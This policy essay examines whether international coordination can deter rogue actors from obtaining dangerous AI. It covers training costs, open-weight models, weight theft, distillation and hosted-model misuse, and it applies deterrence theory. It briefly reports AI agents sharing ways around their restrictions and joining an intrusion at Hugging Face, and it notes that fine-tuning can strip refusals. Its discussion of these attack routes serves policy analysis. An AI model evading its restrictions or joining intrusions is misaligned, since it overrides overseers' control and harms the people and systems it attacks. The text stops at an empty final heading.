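# Can international coordination deter rogue actors from building dangerous advanced AI systems?

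## Who rogue actors are, and the case for stopping them by coordination

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can now do work that used to need a team of specialists, and some of that work is dangerous, such as finding security flaws in the software behind a power grid or planning laboratory experiments with a virus. International coordination against rogue actors is the attempt by governments and AI companies to keep these abilities away from people who would use them for mass harm. It consists of agreements about who may buy the specialised chips that AI runs on, how closely developers guard their best models, and what happens to anyone who gets around the rules. Most of this exists only on paper, but in September 2026 the two countries that matter most, China and the United States, agreed to establish a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent*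 (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

### What makes an actor rogue

A rogue actor is a person, group, company or pariah state that seeks a dangerous AI system outside accepted rules. A system can be dangerous because it could give its holder the means to cause mass harm, or because it could escape human control. Authors differ on which actors they include. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind terrorist groups and small pariah states in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how states should handle AI far more capable than people. A group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in London in April 2026 preferred the phrase "non-state actors". Their statement, published in full in Tsinghua University's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026), applies the phrase to individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental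 bodies with the intent and capacity to misuse AI.

Four kinds of actor fit the wider definition. A terrorist group aims to cause harm. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues count 13 dead and more than 5,000 injured, and describe the group's expertise as limited. A criminal enterprise wants money and harms others as a side effect. A malicious developer is a company or laboratory whose owners intend their system for attack, or for sale to attackers, and it may look like any other technology firm from outside. A pariah state is a government that most others shun, and it has its own territory, police and spies. These categories can overlap. North Korea is a state, but it has also acted like a criminal enterprise, taking billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, according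 to Hendrycks and colleagues.

All of these actors are malicious, unlike the careless developer, which wants a safe product but skimps on testing. This difference affects the remedy more than the size of a possible disaster. A careless firm will usually answer a regulator's letters and fix a fault once somebody points it out, whereas a malicious firm will hide the fault or was relying on it.

An AI system that slips out of control is a different problem, since no one has to intend it. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes two cases involving OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own). In the spring of 2026, a group of them posted about 18,000 messages on a defunct German wiki, sharing ways around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Khalid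 mentions no outside attacker in either case. The two problems overlap when a rogue actor deliberately releases such a system as a weapon. ChaosGPT, an early agent instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing, but Hendrycks and colleagues take it as a hint of what someone might try with a more capable agent.

### Building, obtaining and misusing

What a rogue actor needs depends on how an AI model is made. A model consists mainly of a set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs large amounts of data through the model, and a program adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that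 wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as multiplying two numbers. The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as a key determinant of what a model can do. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, or several trillion trillion operations each. The treaty they propose would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Both models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their weights. Many other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. A frontier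 model, open or closed, is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

A rogue actor could therefore build a system, which takes chips, data and researchers; obtain one that somebody else has trained, by download, purchase or theft; or misuse one that stays on its owner's servers, as a customer. The costs differ enormously. Chan notes in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, that several hundred dollars is enough for access to a frontier model. The route also determines who can intervene: chip sellers can obstruct a builder, whoever guards the weights can obstruct a thief, and the company running the model can cut off a customer. Once weights are public, nobody can block access to them, which is why the London signatories call frontier open-weight releases irreversible.

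### How the proposal arose

The London meeting was the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first, near Oxford in October 2023, with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. In a statement included in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the participants wrote that governments have a responsibility to prevent worst-case outcomes from "malicious or careless actors", and that frontier systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction.

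IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued in Beijing in March, sets five "red lines" for AI. Two of them are that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and that none should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. The statement also calls for measures against the spread of the most dangerous technologies, and for access to world markets to depend on domestic rules that meet a global standard. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice six months later, lists "malicious use" and loss of control as possible causes of catastrophe for all of humanity. It calls for a global contingency plan and, in the longer term, an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause such a catastrophe.

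The 2024 texts are mostly about what developers and regulators should do with systems they already have. Rogue actors became a central concern only in 2026, when the London signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and added that some damage was now likely. The scientists who signed these statements cannot bind governments, and none of the statements contains a full argument that coordination would work.

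### The argument in five premises

One can put such an argument together from the statements and the longer proposals. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Dangerous AI systems need inputs that only a few companies and states hold.
2. Those holders can agree to refuse suspect customers and to watch for suspect projects.
3. They will keep the agreement.
4. If a project slips through, somebody will find it in time.
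5. A rogue actor who faces all this gives up or fails.

Premise 1 is strongest against an actor who wants to build a model rather than use an existing one. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to push the research forward. Chan adds that American and Chinese laboratories develop and run the vast majority of top models, and that the same two countries have the most powerful computing clusters. But Zheng Lefeng, who answers Chan in the same collection, denies that AI is a centralised technology at all, and thinks it spreads far faster than any earlier strategic technology. Both seem right, since few actors can make the best model but many can use last year's. The premise therefore holds only while the dangerous models are those near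 the frontier.

In premise 2, "refuse" means turning down an order for chips, keeping weights unpublished, or training a model to decline certain requests. "Watch" means knowing where the chips are and who has been trying to abuse a model. Chan wants common safety guidelines because a malicious user can otherwise look for the laxest system in either country, which he calls "safety arbitrage". He also wants the two governments to share what they learn about would-be attackers, and to keep a hotline open in case somebody attacks one country and makes it look like the work of another country.

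Such a deal should be easier to reach than most arms control agreements because, as Zheng observes, neither side has to limit its own AI. Both only have to keep the most dangerous AI from third parties. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development because militaries want the abilities it would rule out, but even they see a shared interest in denying those abilities to terrorists. However, the first intergovernmental talks, in Geneva in May 2024, led to nothing of substance by Zheng's account. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reports an American suggestion, not yet adopted, that US and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information.

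Keeping the agreement is harder than making it, since a chip seller who turns a customer away achieves nothing if a competitor takes the order. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how a treaty limiting AI might one day relax its rules, assumes that no signatory can switch off another's AI infrastructure. The great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, which looks like a weak incentive where the stakes are military. Finke also assumes that some states with a smaller but real capability may never sign. Scher and colleagues expect little trust between the parties and rely on verification, meaning that each can check whether the others do what they promised. Neither approach closes the gap left by holdouts, the states or companies that stay outside an agreement or do not enforce it, and a rogue actor needs only one.

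For premise 4, the same draft treaty combines supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and ordinary espionage to find hidden projects. Its members would then apply diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt the work. They would have to do this in time, because once someone has trained a system that can do catastrophic harm merely by running, controls have to cover everyone who can run it. Scher and colleagues accept that this would take more invasive measures than the ones they propose, and they also find it hard to predict how well detection and enforcement would succeed. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes traditional weapons easier to control. Somebody may notice how much power a warehouse full of chips draws,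 but perhaps only the company that runs a model will ever see what someone asks it through a customer account.

### Deterring, preventing, and the problem of a single success

Premise 5 does not distinguish deterrence from prevention. An actor is deterred if it considers its prospects and chooses not to try, and prevented if it tries and fails. A threat of punishment can only deter, but an obstacle can do either, depending on whether the actor knows about it beforehand and cares. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on a similar distinction. They would constrain the intent of rival superpowers by threatening sabotage, and limit the capability of terrorists by keeping chips and models from them. Deterrence is also much harder to measure than prevention, because attacks that nobody attempts can't be counted.

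Even if all five premises describe what usually happens, the effort may still be inadequate, because one success may be enough. If a single powerful AI gets loose, Hendrycks and colleagues write, "there may be no wrestling back control". If *n* groups try, each with an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, ten attempts give a chance of about 10%, and a hundred attempts give 63%. Deterrence lowers *n* and prevention lowers *p*, and cutting either one tenfold brings the 63% back down to about 10%. These numbers are only for illustration, and real attempts would not be independent, since one stolen set of weights could serve every group that got a copy.

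The objection's strength depends on the harm. It is strong for an AI that escapes control and for a pathogen that spreads by itself. It is weaker for most cyberattacks, because defenders can repair the damage and close the hole. Coordination that stopped nine attempts in ten would be a great success against extortion, but it might be worthless against a superintelligence. The London signatories expected some damage but thought urgent action could keep it below the scale of a whole society. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive even the catastrophes that people might cause with AI as a tool, and they regard loss of control as the less reversible danger.

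### Three invented actors

Whether an actor gives up or fails depends a good deal on who it is, as three invented cases illustrate.

The first is an apocalyptic sect with $100 million and some trained scientists among its members. They want a catastrophe and don't fear prison or death, so threats will do little to deter them. Obstacles might persuade the sect to switch to an easier weapon, though that would be only a limited success. If they don't, coordination has to make the sect's attempts fail.

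A ransomware gang, which locks its victims' computer files and demands payment to release them, has $10 million, and its members want to stay rich and out of prison. They have a lot to lose and other ways to make money, so a moderate rise in the risk of arrest might deter them. They also need the least of any rogue actor, because they can use a model that somebody else has trained and have no reason to build one.

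The last is a malicious company with $1 billion, in a state whose government tolerates it. Other governments could threaten the owners' property and bank accounts, but the police at home will not intervene. Unlike the sect, the company can openly order equipment, rent buildings and recruit engineers by posing as an ordinary business. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 high-end AI chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, the gang's whole fortune would buy about 320 chips, the sect's 3,200 and the company's 32,000, leaving nothing for electricity or staff.

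## Ways a rogue actor could obtain a dangerous AI system

The case for coordination starts from the premise that dangerous AI systems need inputs that only a few companies and states hold. How true that is depends on how an actor obtains such a system. It could train a model from scratch, adapt one whose weights are public, steal weights, copy a model by collecting its answers, or misuse a hosted model as a paying customer. These methods cost from a few hundred dollars to hundreds of millions, and the people who could refuse the actor differ for each one.

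### Training a model from scratch

A group that wants to train its own model needs chips, data, experienced engineers and several months without interruption. The cost of the chips is the easiest to estimate. To estimate it, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, divides the floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training run by the useful FLOP that one chip performs in an hour. This gives the number of chip-hours, which it multiplies by the hourly rent for a chip.

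Epoch assumes a chip with the top speed of Nvidia's H100, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so this estimate assumes they average 40% of that speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (1.44 × 10¹⁸ per hour). At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Scher and colleagues' estimate for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, would take about 3.5 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million.

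Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour is now too low, though it used to be fair. In mid-October 2026, the price in actual transactions was $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Size of run | Chip-hours | At $2.00 | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 million | $6.9 million | $9.5 million | $12.3 million |
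| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | $190 million | $245 million |

The method seems to give sensible results. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, the model it built DeepSeek-R1 from, and priced them at $5.6 million using the $2 rate. The rents are less certain. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips. If rents fell by a third, every figure in the last two columns would too. A surplus might also make the owners of idle chips less selective about their customers.

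Large developers pay less than these rents. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that estimates based on cloud rents were, on average, about twice as high as more detailed estimates of a training run's cost, because these developers usually own their chips or have private rental deals. A sect renting through a front company probably wouldn't get such a deal.

The final training run is also only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Epoch adds that a competitor who learns what works from frontier developers could repeat the results for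 a fraction of the original cost, and a rogue developer's budget would depend heavily on the size of that fraction.

If a follower needs three times the computing of the final run, to cover experiments and failed attempts, computing for the smaller model would cost $29 million at the transaction price. Forty staff at $400,000 each for a year would add $16 million and data perhaps $5 million, for a total of about $50 million. For the larger model, computing would cost $570 million, 150 staff for eighteen months $90 million, and data $30 million, for a total of roughly $690 million. The multiplier, salaries and data costs are guesses. OpenAI used ten times the computing of the final run, and at that ratio the computing alone would cost $95 million for the smaller model and $1.9 billion for the larger.

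Even the larger model would probably fall short of the frontier. According to Epoch's estimates, which Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Those estimates are based on hardware use and energy rather than rental prices. If the two methods still differ by a factor of two, a 10²⁶ run would cost only about $100 million on the same basis.

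Chip sellers, cloud companies and the governments that license chip exports can all deny a builder access to chips if they notice the project. Finishing the smaller training run in three months takes about 1,600 chips, and the larger takes about 32,000. A cloud company might overlook a customer renting 1,600 chips, but it would surely notice one renting 32,000. If the authorities find the project before the run ends, they can seize the chips. After that, they have to find every copy of the weights, and a copy fits on a few ordinary hard drives.

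Nobody has publicly identified a terrorist group or criminal gang that has trained its own capable general-purpose model. Sellers on criminal forums have advertised unrestricted chatbots since 2023, but the best known of the early ones, WormGPT, reportedly ran on an older open-weight model. The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that gangs haven't trained such models, since they have little reason to build what they can get for free. It is weaker evidence about companies with a friendly government, because their training runs would look like anyone else's.

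### Adapting an open-weight model

A rogue actor has little reason to spend $50 million on the smaller model in the table, because models of that size, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, are free to download. The actor can then train the model further on material it chooses, which takes a very small share of the original computing, a few competent engineers and perhaps some weeks. Further training can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

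Running the model is cheap too. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper from Ornn, which sells data on chip prices, compared eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones in September 2026. The cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Someone who rents chips and runs the model privately pays between $0.12 and $0.35 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) if the chips are never idle. At the higher price, $10,000 buys almost 29 billion tokens. A small group would leave its chips idle much of the time and pay several times more per token, but the expense would still be minor.

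Privacy probably matters more to a malicious user than the savings. When a group runs a model on its own machines, no company sees its requests, and there is no account to close.

The developer can refuse access only when it decides whether to publish. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a short news summary, describes a hacking tool that directs AI models. Its makers published it in July 2026 for testing defences, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. The tool disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October, but 7,596 of the 8,427 exposed control panels for it found in web data between June and late November first appeared after that date. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and professional testers, so this is not a count of attackers. The figures still suggest that withdrawal came too late to stop the spread, and published weights are just as easy to copy.

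This matters only if the public models are dangerous enough. They trail the best closed models, and a developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that anyone adapting the model would have to find that material and know how to use it. An actor without a laboratory also gets much less from the same model. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, warns against judging the danger by the model alone. He thinks AI tools for biological design are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online.

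### Stealing weights

Theft is the only way for an actor without a great deal of money to get its own copy of a frontier model. A thief doesn't need chips or a research team, only the skills to break in or one employee who is willing to help. It is hard to predict how long a theft would take, since an insider with the right access might need a day, while outsiders might try for a year and fail.

A thief would still need hardware to run a stolen model. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 high-end chips, the hardware for even a very large model would cost no more than a few million dollars, and renting it would be cheaper. The thief would avoid the hundreds of millions of dollars the developer spent on training.

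Only the developer can prevent the theft of a model's weights, by guarding them well, although a government can help. Others learn of a theft later, if at all, and even the developer may not notice it, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. LLaMA was harmless by present standards, but Meta had no way to get the weights back. Authorities would have a slightly better chance of recovering weights from a thief who wants to be the only holder, because there may be just a few copies. A raid could in principle recover all of them, but the authorities could never be sure that no others remained.

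### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get a small model that performs nearly as well as a large one. The method also works on someone else's model if the owner does not notice or does not object.

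In an early demonstration in 2023, Stanford University researchers spent less than $600 to train the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, followed simple instructions about as well as the OpenAI model, but it was much less capable than frontier models and not dangerous. A serious attempt today would need a strong open-weight model, far more answers from the model being copied, and engineers who know which questions to ask it. It would probably take weeks or months and cost somewhere between thousands and millions of dollars. That is still much cheaper than training from scratch, because most of the computing was already done when the open-weight model was trained.

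Distillation can copy general skills, such as programming or planning, from thousands of innocent-looking exchanges. It is less effective at copying knowledge that the teacher model refuses to give, because those answers never enter the training data. The copy itself, however, need not refuse any requests. A malicious developer might therefore copy broad abilities from a well-guarded model and look for the dangerous details elsewhere.

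The company that hosts the teacher model can hinder distillation by limiting how many questions each customer may ask, or by closing accounts that look like copying. It has to act while the copying is under way, because closing an account doesn't remove the answers already saved. A copier who has spread its questions over many accounts or companies may lose very little when one account is closed. Each company sees only its own part of the traffic, so distillation is one of the clearer cases for developers to share information.

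### Misusing a hosted model

A rogue actor can become an AI company's customer in a few minutes, and Chan notes that this costs a few hundred dollars. The customer needs no chips or servers and hardly any technical skill to use a model close to the best in the world. Chan imagines hundreds or thousands of AI agents searching in parallel for weaknesses in a bank or a power company. An attacker could start such a search with a stolen payment card.

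The hosting company has more control over this route than anyone has over the others. It can train the model to decline harmful requests, add filters, check who its customers are, and review suspicious conversations afterwards. Because the weights never leave its servers, it can also fix a safeguard for every user at once. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the criminal already had the victims' data.

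Illicit resale weakens a hosting company's control over who uses its model. A reseller gains access through fraud or by taking over other people's accounts, then sells that access. The company can see the reseller's account but not the person using it. When the company closes that account, the reseller can move its customers to another, so finding the reseller is more effective than pursuing the customers.

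### What malicious users did in 2025 and 2026

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, is the best recent account of criminal use of AI. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used software that steers AI agents through an intrusion, much of it written to test defences. For the models themselves, they turned to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the channel through which a customer's programs send requests to a model. Open models and illegal resellers are the two cheapest of the five routes.

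According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. AI agents did work faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run on a large scale. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the agency expects that this could change. It thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attackers' abilities were far below the state-level cyberattack abilities that the London signatories predicted non-state actors would have within a year of April 2026, although that year is not yet over.

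The rise is recent enough to warrant some caution. Three weeks earlier, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), officials were pointing to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible, since attackers can exploit old flaws more often without using the new ones, but neither included a count of attacks.

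The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a similar warning on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that AI-assisted campaigns had been hitting several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI announced no arrests and did not say who was responsible. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the work.

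According to Martin, the FBI had already warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of the attack tools. Any published figures for "malicious use" may therefore count ransomware gangs and intelligence services together, even though a measure aimed at one would not necessarily affect the other.

There is much less to report about terrorists. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. That May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and federal investigators later said that he too had consulted an AI chat program. Both men used consumer AI products, and the attacker was the only person who died in each case. It isn't clear that AI made either attack possible, because people found such information long before chatbots existed.

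Chan's list of what non-state actors might do with AI ranges from personalised phishing to biological weapons and autonomous drones. So far, most public evidence is of the less catastrophic uses. This evidence may underrepresent the more catastrophic ones, because agencies mainly detect conspicuous attackers. A group working quietly on a pathogen with a downloaded model would not appear in any of these reports.

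### What each invented actor could afford

The ransomware gang, with $10 million, would spend nearly all of it on the final training run of the smaller model in the table, leaving too little for staff or mistakes. It has no reason to try, because open-weight models and resold access cost almost nothing and are what real criminals were using in 2026. It could also pay for distillation, but would gain little unless hosting companies became much better at keeping criminals out.

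Theft suits the gang better, since it already breaks into companies for a living. The attack tools that the NCSC describes would help the gang more against a careless developer than a careful one, because they find known weaknesses. If the gang stole a frontier model's weights, it would probably demand money from the owner or look for a buyer, as it does with other stolen data.

The sect has $100 million and could train the smaller model for about $50 million, if following others' work really is that cheap. At OpenAI's ratio of research to final runs, computing and staff together would cost more than the sect has. In either case, the result would be a model it could have downloaded. For the 10²⁶ run, computing alone would exceed its budget. The sect can easily afford to adapt an open-weight model or distil a better one, and one of its believers might be able to get a job at an AI company.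 Its members could also use hosted models, though someone might read their requests.

Most of what the sect lacks is something other than AI. Qi suggests looking first at how much a tool adds to what an actor can already do. By that measure, trained scientists with money and a laboratory may gain more from a mediocre model than the gang would from an excellent one. The sect's prospects depend more on whether today's open-weight models are good enough for such people than on the price of chips.

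The malicious company can afford all five routes. With $1 billion, it could pay for a 10²⁶ run, including staff and data, as long as the whole project used no more than four or five times the computing of the final run. A good developer could stay within that limit by following others' work, but not if it had to discover everything for itself. The company could not pay for OpenAI's 2024 research programme, let alone research at the present frontier. The sensible plan would therefore be to start from an open-weight model, distil what it could from hosted ones, and spend its money on improvements that aren't freely available. Because it would look like an ordinary technology firm, it could do much of this openly.

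These budgets also apply only if each actor works alone. Weights are easy to copy and sell, so a gang that stole a frontier model could supply the sect for far less than the $190 million that the sect cannot raise.

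## Deterrence by threat: punishing builders, sponsors and host states

The last premise in the case for coordination is that rogue actors who face refusals, surveillance and possible penalties will give up or fail. It is better if they give up, because then nobody has to find or stop the project. Governments can try to make them give up by threatening prison for people who build a dangerous system, sanctions for states that help them and, as a last resort, sabotage or force. These threats would probably deter some rogue actors and have almost no effect on others.

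### What makes a threat work

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to discourage an attack. Deterrence by punishment increases the harm an attacker expects to suffer, as when a nuclear power promises to retaliate. Deterrence by denial lowers the attacker's chance of getting what it wants. Denial can work even on an attacker who doesn't fear punishment, just as a good lock can keep out a burglar who doesn't mind prison.

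Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, extend both ideas to groups without territory. Either method needs a target that understands the threat and weighs harms against benefits at least to some extent. Punishment also requires that the government can harm something the target values more than acting, and that the threat is credible, meaning the target believes the government can carry it out and would want to. Credibility usually depends on attribution, which means finding out who carried out or backed an act.

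A threat of punishment also works only when the target expects the government to leave it alone if it complies. Otherwise, it gains nothing by complying. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore compare deterrence to a bargain, which is impossible when the two sides want exactly opposite things.

### When an actor would try

A simple rule shows how these conditions fit together. An actor tries if

(1 − *p*)·*s*·*B* − *c* − *p*·*L* > 0

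Here *p* is the chance that somebody stops the project, *s* is the chance that it succeeds if nobody does, and *B* is what success is worth to the actor. *c* is what the actor gives up to make the attempt, and *L* is the punishment if somebody stops it. *B*, *c* and *L* can be in any units, as long as all three use the same ones.

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *s* is 0.2, *B* is 100 and *c* is 5. The expected benefit is 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14, which leaves 9 after the cost of trying. With a 30% chance of being imposed, a punishment of 20 subtracts 6, leaving 3, so the actor still tries. A punishment of 40 subtracts 12, leaving −3, so the actor is deterred. The break-even punishment is 30.

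| Chance of being stopped (*p*) | Cost (*c*) | Punishment (*L*) | Net value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 20 | +3 | tries |
| 0.3 | 5 | 40 | −3 | deterred |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0 | +9 | tries |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0 | +1 | tries |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0 | +4 | tries |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0 | −4 | deterred |

The last four rows describe an actor with nothing to lose. Punishment does not affect its decision, but obstacles do. In this example, raising only the chance of failure or only the cost is not enough to deter it, but raising both is.

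A fanatic may value success far more. If *B* is 1,000, the obstacles in the last row leave a net value of +50, and the actor keeps trying until *p* passes 0.95. Denial doesn't deter such an actor, but raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 still cuts the chance of a successful attack from 14% to 6%.

The rule can also account for the offer. Suppose an actor that does nothing still has a chance *q* of suffering the same punishment, perhaps for earlier crimes. Then only the extra risk, *p* − *q*, can deter it. In the second row of the table, a *q* of 0.2 reduces the expected punishment from 12 to 4 and raises the net value from −3 to +5. The threat no longer deters the actor, even though the penalty and the quality of policing are unchanged.

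None of these numbers comes from a real group, which would have to act on its own guess at *p*. The rule also leaves out punishment after a successful attack. That punishment matters a great deal to a government that sponsors attackers, but very little to an attacker who expects to die.

The ransomware gang has a large *L*. The malicious company has a large *L* only to the extent that foreign governments can reach its property. The apocalyptic sect has an *L* close to zero and an enormous *B*.

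### The dispute over terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American officials and scholars decided that deterrence would do little to stop terrorists, and the Bush administration said so in its 2002 National Security Strategy. Trager and Zagorcheva find three reasons behind this view: that terrorists are irrational, that they care too much about their cause to fear punishment, and that they have no "return address" at which to retaliate. In *How to Deter Terrorism*, Kroenig and Pavel (2012) respond to much the same argument, that terrorists, unlike the old Soviet leadership, are irrational and will accept any loss.

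The first reason is the weakest. Terrorist groups generally rank their priorities and choose tactics that serve them, and some have cooperated with governments whose beliefs they despise. Groups that behave this way are rational enough for a threat to affect them.

Commitment to a cause is a more serious obstacle. Trager and Zagorcheva first answer that a large attack also requires financiers, suppliers, organisers and sometimes a friendly government, many of whom have more to lose than the person carrying the bomb. An AI project has similar helpers. The sect might need a broker to get chips, a landlord with a data centre, or a hired engineer who has trained large models before. Each of them probably values money and liberty more than the sect's goal of ending the world, and the threat of a long prison sentence for knowingly helping could deter them. That threat would not help if the sect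 downloads a model and adapts it with its own members.

Their second suggestion is to punish early steps. The September 11 plot took about five years and involved recruitment, financing, visas and flying lessons. Smaller penalties work at the start of such a plot because nobody can be sure that it will succeed. If *s* is 0.1 instead of 0.2, a punishment of 20, which did not deter the actor in the table, now does, since 7 − 5 − 6 = −4. But early steps are also the hardest to detect, as Trager and Zagorcheva concede, and with AI they look especially innocent. Downloading an open-weight model is legal almost everywhere, and a great many people besides the sect would be doing it.

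Trager and Zagorcheva would deter groups that don't fear death or prison by threatening their cause. Their example is the 1996 fighting between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia. Israel's bombardment failed to stop Hezbollah's rockets. The United States then brokered an agreement under which Hezbollah would not attack inside Israel, and Israel and its local allies would not attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva thought the agreement had generally held, but Israel and Hezbollah were at war again within a year after the article appeared. Ten years of partial restraint is still a considerable achievement against a group that many people considered undeterrable.

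A similar bargain might keep dangerous groups apart. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a government with limited resources should promise to concentrate them on whichever group proves most dangerous, so that each group has a reason to be less dangerous than the next. They also think threats and concessions could dissuade local insurgents in the Philippines from helping al-Qaeda. A government applying this approach to AI would treat a gang that sells a stolen model to mass murderers far more harshly than one that only demands a ransom for it. The gang could comply and stay in business. This is an unattractive offer for a government to make, but the gang might well accept it.

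The sect has no comparable cause that a government could threaten. If it wants everyone dead, it and a government have no outcome they both prefer to fighting. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that threats cannot deter a highly committed group with exactly opposed aims, and they warn that such a group may stay quiet while it prepares a bigger attack. They think such groups are rare and, from the American point of view, would include only parts of al-Qaeda. But even one such group with dangerous advanced AI may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

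Some threats might move even the sect, such as threats against its members' families. Trager and Zagorcheva decline to explore these and note that they could win a group more support. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues more generally that terrorists can be deterred in principle, but only with a brutality that the United States would not and should not adopt. On that view, a lack of credibility is as much an obstacle as fanaticism, and international coordination makes it worse because every participating government must be willing to carry out a joint threat.

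Denial has fewer of these problems. Trager and Zagorcheva think it can work against every type of group, and Kroenig and Pavel also give it a large part. The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence for the post-9/11 era* credits Kroenig and Pavel with a role in the first US government-wide strategy for deterring terrorist networks. In 2003, Iyman Faris, an al-Qaeda recruit who had been looking into ways to bring down the Brooklyn Bridge, told his superiors in code that "the weather is too hot". He meant that the bridge was too well protected and he would fail, not that he feared prison in particular.

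Few cases have a written record like this. NSI (2024), in a review for the US military, found that research on deterring terrorism began only about two decades ago and is still small compared with research on deterrence between states. Trager and Zagorcheva make a good case that threats can deter the people around a terrorist, but there is much less evidence that threats deter the most determined terrorists themselves.

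### Aum Shinrikyo

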